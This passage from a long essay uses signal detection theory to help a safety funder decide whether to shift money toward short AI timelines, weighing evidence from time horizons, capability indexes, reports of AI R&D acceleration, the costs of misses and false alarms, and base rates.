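Suppose that horizons in late 2026 average one doubling longer in S than in N, with a standard deviation of one doubling between worlds in each state. A perfect measurement would then have a d′ of 1. The three treatments of cheating suggest measurement noise with a standard deviation of about two doublings, which would lower d′ to 0.45.

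METR's tracker has also run out of range, and since May 2026 it has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The measure was steadier for models well inside the range. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, the new figures generally fell within the old confidence intervals. But if a funder knows only that a model is somewhere above 16 hours, the likelihood ratio is the share of S worlds above that mark divided by the share of N worlds above it. With d′ at 1 and the mark one standard deviation below the N average, the shares are 98 and 84 per cent, and the ratio is 1.16. A longer scale might have shown a reading two standard deviations above the N average, which has a ratio of 4.5.

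*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI models, its staff found none of the designs useful.

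This may be better evidence than another doubling, because a system that does all AI research must be able to decide what is worth testing. If models would fail this task at this date in 70 per cent of S worlds and 90 per cent of N worlds (illustrative figures), the failure lowers the probability of S from 20 to 16 per cent, while success would have raised it to 43 per cent.

### Indexes of general capability

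Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has risen steadily for years, and among the models METR tested, a rise of about five points corresponded to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Most forecasters expected a steady rise, so the limit above applies to it. A change of pace would be more informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that on public models alone one could still argue that there was a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

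Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic complaint about such indices, arguing that AI capability has no scale on which each step is the same size, as a degree Celsius is. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, so an apparent speed-up in progress may come only from the choice of scale. Task horizons have this problem too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

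Lewis's objection applies mainly to how the funder estimates the likelihood ratio. The ratio itself depends only on how probable a reading is in each state, and stretching or squeezing the scale changes both probabilities by the same factor. But the funder estimates those probabilities by drawing a line through past scores and extending it to 2029, and the result depends on the scale.

### AI systems that do AI research

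S is a claim about AI research, so measurements of how much of that research AI systems already do should separate the two states best. The most detailed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks on it and found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead, though human researchers still directed the work.

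This surprised people who follow the subject closely. Thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. So the result could be strong evidence for S, depending on how likely it would be in N. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the result had a 30 per cent probability in S and 10 per cent in N, the probability of S would rise from 20 to 43 per cent. If catching up and spending make the result 20 per cent likely in N, the probability of S would rise to only 27 per cent.

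Outsiders can't do much to settle this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying the details would help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the funder with METR's conclusion and little means of checking how much the underlying data favour S.

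Staff surveys look like weaker evidence. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. In May 2026 METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Enthusiastic users of a new tool would probably report large gains in N too.

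It can be hard to tell from inside an AI company even whether a warning sign has already appeared. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 2026 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Performance on real work

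OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish real research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI also reported more research activity, but this does not establish faster scientific progress, as noted in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

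Naam reads these data as evidence against short timelines. He estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from the benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. METR had expected some gap, because its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and its human testers lacked the context that an experienced employee has. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) also links to its finding that project maintainers would not accept many AI-written code changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests.

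How much this should lower the probability of S is less clear. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. That delay would push some worlds past the end of 2029, but a large gap between tests and real work in 2026 seems likely in S too. Naam's better evidence is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. But four months is short, and researchers may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate in both states. The likelihood ratio is probably slightly below 1.

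### Evidence that overlaps

Many of these indicators rest on the same measurements, so even if most of them point to S, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent indicators would be. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the best models' horizon at 30 to 40 hours, a figure he derived from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. When METR could not get a firm horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, it judged the model by OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. A forecast by an expert who has studied METR's graph is not independent of the graph either.

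Suppose there are n indicators, each with the same d′, and that any two of them have correlation ρ within each state. This is the tendency of indicators to be too high or too low together, beyond what S or N itself explains. Averaging them leaves the distance between the states at d′ and shrinks the variance to (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Dividing the distance by the new standard deviation gives

```
combined d′  =  d′ × √( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )
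```

Five independent indicators with a d′ of 0.5 combine to 1.12. If ρ is 0.6, they combine to only 0.61.

| Number of indicators, each with d′ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 2.24 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 0.91 | 0.65 |

If the correlation ρ between indicators were 0.6, a thousand of them would provide less information than two independent ones. Kaur makes the same correction for safety tests whose prompts come from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the test's effective sample size is only about 29 per cent of the number of prompts.

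Ignoring the overlap leads to overconfidence. Suppose all five indicators read 1. Each has a likelihood ratio of about 1.45 alone, and a funder who multiplies the five ratios gets 6.5, which raises S from 20 to 62 per cent. If ρ is 0.6, the correct combined ratio is 1.7, which raises S to only 30 per cent. At a cost ratio of 1, where the probability threshold is 50 per cent, the funder would pivot when the evidence doesn't support it.

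If a funder already has five such indicators, a sixth of the same sort raises the combined d′ by less than 0.01. An equally good indicator whose errors are independent of theirs would raise it to 0.79. So a different sort of evidence, such as records of which research decisions people still make, would probably help more than another benchmark.

### Estimating d′ for an event that happens once

When similar cases recur, researchers can measure d′ by counting hits and false alarms. They convert the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into standard deviations on a bell curve and subtract the second from the first. A medical test that flags 84 per cent of people with a disease and 16 per cent of people without it has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2.

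*Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, by Scurich, John and Burns, reproduces values that the psychologists Hal Arkes and Barbara Mellers collected in 2002. The table gives some of them, with the error rate each implies when the criterion is midway between the two averages.

| Test or forecast | d′ | Error rate in each state |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Forces Qualification Test, predicting job success in the Navy | 0.6–0.8 | 34–38% |
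| Eyewitness identification of a face | 0.8 | 34% |
| Tornado forecasts | 1.0 | 31% |
| Rain forecasts in Chicago | 1.5 | 23% |
| Expert reading of cervical cancer tests | 1.6 | 21% |
| PSA blood test for prostate cancer | 2.0 | 16% |
| Polygraph (two sources) | 1.5–2.7 | 9–23% |

Scurich and colleagues note that common diagnostic tests mostly have a d′ between 1 and 2, and that values of 3 or more are rare. The Navy test may be the closest match to timeline evidence, because it also uses a present score to predict a later outcome. If so, the d′ of 1 in the running example is generous. The range for the polygraph shows that estimates can differ a lot even when there are past cases to count.

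We will observe only one AI timeline. If it turns out to be short, we will have one hit or one miss and no data for estimating the false-alarm rate. Kaur advises testers to try their method on a reference model that definitely has the dangerous capability, but we have no reference world in which timelines are definitely short.

One substitute is to ask forecasters for both likelihoods before the result comes in. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published a forecast for the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year. She recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her median was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40, so she gave about a 20 per cent chance to anything longer than that. Suppose a forecaster with the same distribution and a base rate of 0.2 for S thinks that a horizon above 40 hours has a 40 per cent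 chance in S. The chance in N must then be 15 per cent for the overall chance to be 20 per cent, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. This check can catch inconsistent forecasts, but it can't show whether the 40 per cent was right.

Another substitute is to check past predictions of intermediate milestones. By early March, only weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that she had been much too conservative. That is some evidence for faster progress, though the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she wrote that it was hard to tell capability levels apart in that range. The conclusion also depends on which milestone is checked. thezvi considers *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds up dramatically within a few years, too slow because the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic came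 several months ahead of it. Naam considers the scenario far too fast because it overestimates, by a factor of more than a hundred, the length of real-world tasks that AI can do.

One can also build a model of AI progress, run it many times, and compare the runs that end in S with those that end in N. As a small illustration, suppose that fully automating AI research requires the 80 per cent horizon on real work to double 11.5 more times, from 16 minutes to about 770 hours, or four and a half months of full-time work. This requirement is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4 doublings. The horizon doubles every four months or every seven, with equal probability (Cotra puts the rate for 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year). The 39 months from October 2026 to the end of 2029 allow 9.75 doublings at the fast rate and 5.6 at the slow one.

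In this model, full automation arrives in time in 33 per cent of runs with fast doubling and 7 per cent of runs with slow doubling, so the base rate is 20 per cent. The fast rate occurs in 83 per cent of the S runs and 42 per cent of the N runs, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. A funder who learned for certain that the fast rate was correct would therefore raise the probability of S from 20 to only 33 per cent, because in many runs with fast doubling, full automation still requires more doublings than can occur by 2029.

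Real measurements of the rate are uncertain. If they indicate the correct rate only three times in four, a reading of "fast" has a likelihood ratio of 1.45 and raises S to 27 per cent. Subtracting the converted false-alarm rate from the converted hit rate, as for a medical test, gives a d′ of about 0.5, compared with 1.15 if the funder knew the rate for certain.

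## What a false alarm and a miss cost

The 20 per cent threshold in the running example comes entirely from two invented numbers, 4 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. Each is a regret, the value of the right choice minus the value of the wrong one:

```
cost of a miss         =  value of pivoting in S  −  value of staying in S
cost of a false alarm  =  value of staying in N   −  value of pivoting in N
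```

Suppose the funder has $10 million and values projects by how much they lower the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. The entries below, also invented, are in hundredths of a percentage point.

| | S | N |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year projects | 5 | 2 |
| Ten-year projects | 1 | 3 |

A miss costs 5 − 1 = 4 and a false alarm costs 3 − 2 = 1, as before. The three-year projects have some value in N because a good test for dangerous abilities is still useful in 2034. A funder who forgot this and counted the whole value of the ten-year projects as the cost of a false alarm would set that cost at 3 and get a threshold of 43 per cent.

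Each of the two entries for N averages over very different arrival dates for full automation. If AI systems take over all AI research in 2032, that counts as N, but the ten-year projects still finish four years too late and the funder would have done better to pivot. A false alarm has a high cost only if full automation arrives after about 2036. Two funders who agree on the probability of S can therefore disagree about the cost of a false alarm if, given N, one expects full automation in 2031 and the other expects it in 2045.

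### Each pivot has its own costs

We can't decide whether to pivot without knowing what we would give up and what we would do instead. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives an example from his own work. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and that there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within that time. By transformative AI, he means roughly AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth.

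Let B be the value of the book if it comes out in time, and A the value of the best quick alternative, which for simplicity is the same in both states. Dropping the book gains A in S, where the book would come too late, and loses B − A in N. The threshold is

```
p*  =  (B − A) / ((B − A) + A)  =  1 − A/B
```

If the book is worth twice as much as the alternative, the author should drop it only when the probability of S passes 50 per cent. If it is worth three times as much, the threshold is 67 per cent. Ord's 20 per cent is well below both. He adds that few people work on AI safety now, which makes quick work more valuable. If that raised A to three-quarters of B, the threshold would fall to 25 per cent, and the author should still write the book, but by a small margin. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the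 time.

Delaney (2026) makes the same point about people in *What timelines to act on*. He argues that staff at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. A student can contribute little in the next two years, and so loses little from a miss.

### What goes into each cost

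Some of these losses would show up in a funder's accounts, but the larger ones are matters of judgement.

| Loss | Error | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice pay for staff on the slow projects | False alarm | Measure, from payroll |
| Retraining people for quick work, and perhaps back again | False alarm | Measure, in fees and hours |
| Projects abandoned half-finished | False alarm | Measure the cost of restarting, judge the value of the results |
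| Senior researchers missing in the late 2030s | False alarm | Estimate how many, judge what they would have done |
| Credibility for the next warning | False alarm | Judge |
| Risk reduction forgone in N | False alarm | Judge |
| Money still unspent when AI research is fully automated | Miss | Measure, but only afterwards |
| Tests and security measures that are not ready | Miss | Count them, judge how much they would have helped |
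| Policy openings that close | Miss | Judge |
| Influence over the leading AI companies, never used | Miss | Judge |
| Risk reduction forgone in S | Miss | Judge |

The value of finishing an abandoned project belongs in the table, but the money already spent on it does not, because that money is gone whatever happens next. Adding up the rows would also overstate the loss, because some of them overlap. The missing senior researchers matter mainly because they would have reduced the risk, so including both them and the forgone risk reduction counts the same loss twice.

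Lost credibility is a real cost of a false alarm, but it is hard to measure. Ord expects some people to dismiss concern about AI when 2027 passes without the events of the scenario *AI 2027*, which many media outlets reported as a sharp prediction although it was meant as an illustration. That loss comes from how people announced their views, so a funder who changes course quietly may avoid most of it. Kaivanto, who applied signal detection theory to AI regulation in 2025, claims that nobody can identify the costs of the two errors for general-purpose AI.

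### The argument from extinction

A cost ratio of 4 will look absurdly low to many people, because a miss could contribute to human extinction while a false alarm wastes some grants. On this view, no number of wasted grants is as bad as extinction, so the cost ratio is infinite, the probability threshold is zero, and the funder should pivot however weak the evidence for S is.

The first premise treats extinction as the cost of the miss. But the funder's choice makes only a small difference to whether extinction happens. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor use a formula that keeps the two apart in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on which timelines offer the most scope to do good. They are concerned with AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity:

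```
value of work against takeover  =  reduction in the probability of takeover
                                   × value of the future without takeover
```

Suppose the risk in S is 30 per cent before the funder does anything. The ten-year projects would lower it to 29.99 per cent and the three-year projects to 29.95. The loss from a miss is the difference, 0.04 percentage points, times the value of the future. That loss may still be enormous, since the future may be very valuable.

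The second premise is that a false alarm costs only money. It would be true if N were safe, but in N advanced AI still arrives in most worlds, only later, and the point of training researchers for ten years was to make it less dangerous when it does. Cancelling the scholarships gives up 0.01 percentage points of risk reduction in N, which we also have to multiply by the value of the future. If the future is worth the same in both states, its value cancels:

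```
cost ratio  =  (0.04 × value of the future) / (0.01 × value of the future)  =  4
```

Making the future a thousand times more valuable leaves the ratio at 4. If its value is infinite, both errors are infinitely bad and the ratio is undefined. An argument from infinite value would therefore support keeping the scholarships just as well as cancelling them.

A simple spending model shows the same thing. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a model in which everyone dies if safety research falls short by the time AGI arrives. Even with a median arrival date only ten years away, the best spending rate is no more than 5 per cent of capital a year, because money saved now earns interest and pays for more research later. The rate is low partly because money left over after AGI also counts as valuable. In an earlier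 draft that counted only extinction, the best rate was much higher, and under some conditions the best choice was to spend everything at a certain point. Even then, the funder had to decide when to spend, because money spent in one decade was not available in the next.

Part of the extinction argument is still correct. Ordinary expenses are small compared with a reduction in extinction risk, so notice pay matters mainly because the same money could have reduced the risk in some other way. If someone's present work does nothing about AI risk in either state, they lose only money, time and career prospects in a false alarm. For an accountant who cares a great deal about extinction and could do useful safety work, the cost ratio may be in the hundreds. It is lower for a funder who already pays for safety research.

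The ratio also rises if nearly all the danger is in S. Delaney notes that someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely overall may expect most of it on unusually short timelines, so that the typical catastrophe happens at around the 20th percentile of their timeline. The ratio of 4 assumes equal risk in S and N. If S were ten times as dangerous, and every project removed a fixed share of whatever risk there is, the ratio would be 40 and the threshold about 2.4 per cent. Delaney also gives the opposite case, in which someone who thinks catastrophe very likely may believe that only long timelines leave a real chance of avoiding it, and that work in S would achieve little. For that person a miss does little harm, even though S is the more dangerous state.

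### The value of the future in S and N

The value of the future cancels out only if it is the same in both states, and MacAskill and Taylor think it probably isn't. They compare three timelines, in which AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Assuming no AI takeover in any of them, they estimate that the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more on the medium timeline than on the short one, and 55 to 90 per cent more on the medium timeline than on the long one.

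To get these figures, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all of the future's expected value lies in the chance of a near-best outcome. They split that chance into four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it, and multiply them. A fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future once everything else has gone well, is the same for all dates. They guessed separately, and each cell of the table gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

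| Probability of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of almost all resources by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Power going to people whose values are good enough | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection and of bargaining between value systems | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
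| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

In her first entry, for the 2027 timeline, Taylor gives China a 10 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and a 50 per cent chance that extreme concentration of power follows if it does. She gives the United States an 85 per cent chance of gaining the advantage, and a 22 per cent risk of a coup if it does. The combined risk is about 24 per cent. On longer timelines the coup risk falls, because AI improves more slowly and institutions have more warning, but China's chance of dominance rises to 50 per cent by 2045. These two trends are the main reason the middle date comes out best.

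The product for 2045 in Taylor's column is about 0.16, but the note gives 0.14, and rounding can't explain the difference. If the product is 0.16, Taylor's figures make the future on the medium timeline worth about 75 per cent more than on the long one, not 93 per cent. MacAskill's figures make it worth about 60 per cent more.

Taylor's and MacAskill's products differ by a factor of three to five, mostly because MacAskill is far less hopeful that the people in power will have good enough values. This hardly affects the threshold, because the cost ratio depends only on how each one's figures compare between dates. In the running example, if S means 2027 and N means 2035, the higher value of the future in N makes a false alarm worse. The cost ratio drops from 4 to 3.1 on Taylor's figures and 2.6 on MacAskill's, and the threshold rises from 20 per cent to 24 or 28. If N means 2045, the threshold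 falls to 16 or 19 per cent. Someone who thinks that any future without a takeover is worth about as much as any other would leave it at 20.

Risk reduction is the other half of the cost ratio, and the note gives arguments about it but no estimates. On a longer timeline, the safety community has more money and people by the time they matter. MacAskill and Taylor say the effective altruism community, a charitable movement that funds AI safety work among other causes, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At that pace, the community would be two to six times as large after the eight years from 2027 to 2035. But governments and other funders will also have joined in by then, and the total risk left to reduce is probably smaller.

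They conclude that experienced researchers and policy people who can start at once should probably concentrate on short timelines. They find it plausible that such people could reduce risk by 30 to 50 per cent more there than on the medium timeline, which would be enough to justify the choice. For funders they favour dates nearer 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. A false alarm is therefore relatively worse for the funder in the running example than for the researchers it pays.

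Long timelines deserve even more weight for work meant to improve the future if there is no takeover, such as preventing coups. The value of this work is the improvement it brings times the probability of avoiding takeover, which is higher when there is more time to prepare. If that probability were 60 per cent in S and 80 per cent in N, a cost ratio of 4 would drop to 3, and the threshold would rise to 25 per cent.

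MacAskill and Taylor have little confidence in the numbers. They call the note rough and several of the probabilities "illegible guesses", and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the short timeline the most valuable. They had expected longer timelines to be more valuable until they thought through the effects of China's growing influence. They still maintain that the calculation should include the value of success in each state.

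MacAskill and Taylor count the whole future, including people not yet born. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive now, and on that basis delay does great harm. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that cures ageing would raise this to 1,400. Launching one would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. A pivot towards slowing AI down means that some people die while they wait, which matters more to those with fewer years left. On Bostrom's assumptions, and without discounting the future, someone with 40 years left gains from a one-year delay if it reduces a 20 per cent risk to below 18 per cent. Someone with 70 years left needs a reduction only to about 19 per cent, while someone with five years left needs one to about 2 per cent. Bostrom sets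 aside the interests of future generations, for whom extinction would be the main harm, and in a preface to the paper's forum version he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

### The cost of spending too slowly

The most detailed attempt to quantify something like a miss is a model in Cook and Corlouer (2022), *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They imagine one funder who controls all the money available for AI safety, which they estimate at $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers. The rest grows, at 20 per cent a year at first and about 8.5 per cent in the long run.

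Spending has diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget makes the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast. Influence loses half its value in under three years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. As preparedness increases, the probability that things go well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. A computer searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest probability of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates.

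The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030 at three levels of difficulty. The figure in brackets is the increase in the probability of success from following the best schedule instead of spending a constant 4 per cent a year. Cook and Corlouer thought 4 per cent was above the community's actual rate.

| Difficulty of success | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
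|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5–6.5% (2%) |

With a median of 2030 and a problem of medium difficulty, a funder who keeps spending at 4 per cent gives up a little over a quarter of the attainable probability of success. With the same median and a hard problem, slow spending sacrifices much less, probably because even very fast spending leaves the funder on the flat lower part of the S-curve. A miss lowers the probability of success most when the problem is hard enough to need the money but easy enough for the money to make a difference.

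These figures cover only half of the payoff matrix. Each compares two schedules under one set of beliefs about timelines, and none gives the loss to a funder who spends 30 per cent a year expecting AGI in 2030 when it is really coming in 2050. Cook later added a simulation that comes closer. It draws nearly all the inputs at random and looks for the schedule that does best across the whole range. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. These rates are far below 30 per cent, which suggests that spending fast does badly in many of the simulated worlds. But he used few samples and called the results preliminary.

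Several inputs are now out of date. More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer attributed to the effective altruism community was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed a few weeks after they published. That also undermines the 20 per cent growth rate, which they derived from the same total. The median for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was then 2040, and it has since moved earlier. Their shortest case had a median of 2030, which, according to Ord, is now the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The comparison with 4 per cent may be out of date too, because it reflects funders' spending in 2021 and 2022. The inputs were guesses to begin with, some of which took Cook about five minutes each.

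The model does help compare notice pay with a reduction in extinction risk, a problem the table of losses left open. In Cook and Corlouer's standard case, increasing the $4 billion by a tenth raises their measure of success from 0.317 to 0.332, so an extra $1 million lowers the probability of failure by roughly 0.004 percentage points. If switching to three-year projects costs the funder $500,000 in notice pay and retraining, that money could have reduced the risk by about 0.002 percentage points.

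The funder pays this switching cost in both S and N, so a false alarm costs more and a miss costs less by the same amount. In the running example, the cost of a false alarm rises from 0.01 to 0.012 points and the cost of a miss falls from 0.04 to 0.038, which raises the threshold from 20 per cent to about 24. The exchange rate is only as accurate as the model, but a funder can substitute any other estimate of what its next million dollars would achieve.

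### Changing back after a false alarm

The analysis so far treats the choice as final. Delaney argues that it usually isn't, and that this favours acting on short timelines. People who prepare for short timelines have time to notice and change plans if AI turns out to be slow, but people who prepare for long timelines may find out too late if it turns out to be fast. Cook and Corlouer built a similar asymmetry into their model by assuming that once everyone knows AGI is months away, doubling the research budget adds less than 4 per cent to the research done in the time left.

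Being able to reverse the pivot lowers the cost of a false alarm but not the cost of a miss. Suppose the funder would recognise N after two years and could then recover three-quarters of the loss by changing back. The cost of a false alarm falls from 1 to 0.25, and the threshold falls from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. This calculation doesn't cover whether the funder should wait for more evidence before pivoting.

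Delaney makes an exception for work that has to happen in sequence, such as building a community, because nobody can rush it at the end. The scholarships in the running example are this kind of work. If the funder cancels two intakes of doctoral students and then starts again, the next cohort still needs four or five years, and every later stage of their careers comes two years late. Some supervisors will have moved on as well. The funder can restore the budget in a month, but it recovers much less than three-quarters of the loss, so its threshold stays near 20 per cent. By contrast, a laboratory that moves its engineers from one kind of model testing to another can reverse the decision almost completely.

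People disagree somewhat about how well quick work carries over. MacAskill and Taylor think it builds a research community that could turn to other problems if timelines prove long, though they warn that some slow work can't be postponed without loss. A commenter on Ord's essay agrees that work aimed at short timelines transfers well and rarely does much harm if timelines are long. Another replies that AI companies use the prospect of imminent AI to justify pushing the technology forward, which is the kind of harm the first commenter considers rare. Both could be right, since the first seems to mean research and the second corporate strategy.

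Staying put can close off options too. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that delay often reduces the benefits of an action gradually and sometimes misses the opportunity entirely. If a legislature is drafting an AI law this year, a group that keeps to its ten-year research plan may lose the chance to influence the law, even if N is true. That loss belongs in the N column, where it reduces the net harm of pivoting to policy work.

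Delaney weighs the option value along with several other considerations. Few people work on safety now, and the near future is easier to predict than the distant one. Both are reasons to act on short timelines. Reasons to act on longer ones are that many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, and that AI safety laws may have a better chance under a future American administration. He finds the case for short timelines a bit stronger and tentatively suggests acting on "30th percentile timelines", which means planning for the date by which one thinks AI has a 30 per cent chance of having arrived. He grants that in theory people should weight the effects of their actions under every possible timeline by its probability. The percentile is a shorthand for that, and it gives different forecasters different dates. On the figures in Ord's essay, Kokotajlo would plan for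 a date soon after 2028, and Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, would plan for one between 2031 and 2038.

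## Where a base rate for short timelines could come from

The base rate of 0.2 in the running example is invented. Brooks and Correia also had to guess theirs, but in principle they could have checked it by counting storms. Nobody can count cases of S, because AI systems will take over all AI research at most once. A probability of 20 per cent for S is either a degree of belief or a frequency borrowed from a reference class, a set of past events that seem similar enough to S. Either kind of number can go into the formula for β*, but published figures for something like S range from about 1 per cent to well above 50 per cent.

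### Counting similar events

The best-known attempt to use reference classes is Tom Davidson's 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked what probability of AGI someone should hold if they knew little more than how long people had been trying to build it. By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money. He treated each year since 1956, when the field began, as one attempt, and used past technologies to guess how likely the first attempt was to succeed. Each failure lowers the chance for the next year:

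```
P(success within m more years)  =  m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)
```

Here f is the chance of success in the first year and n is the number of failed years. Davidson's central value for f was 1 in 300. With 70 failed years by 2026, the formula puts the chance of success by the end of 2029 at 3 / (299 + 70 + 3), or 0.8 per cent. If f is 1 in 100, the chance is 1.7 per cent. Davidson's central estimate was 8 per cent by 2036, about twice the formula's result for the same period, because he also counted growth in researchers and computing power as extra attempts.

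He meant the result as a starting point, since it ignores what AI systems can actually do. To get from 0.8 to 20 per cent, a funder would have to think the evidence about AI's abilities is 31 times more probable in S than in N. That is quite possible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits to over 80 per cent in about 16 months. This would be very surprising if AGI were two centuries away, but unsurprising if full automation came in 2032, which also counts as N. Once the funder has ruled out the distant dates, the reference class is little help in telling 2029 from 2032.

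### Asking researchers and forecasters

Since 2016, AI Impacts, the project Grace runs, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading machine-learning venues. It asks when there will be a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the combined answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. AI Impacts published that round in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. The 2023 round gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047, which roughly suggests a little over 10 per cent by the end of 2029.

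When AI Impacts asked researchers when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the most recent answer was 2098. That is 56 years after the date they gave for machines that do every task better than people, which is odd because such machines could presumably do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Only 10 per cent of the researchers it invited replied, and the sample probably includes too few from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

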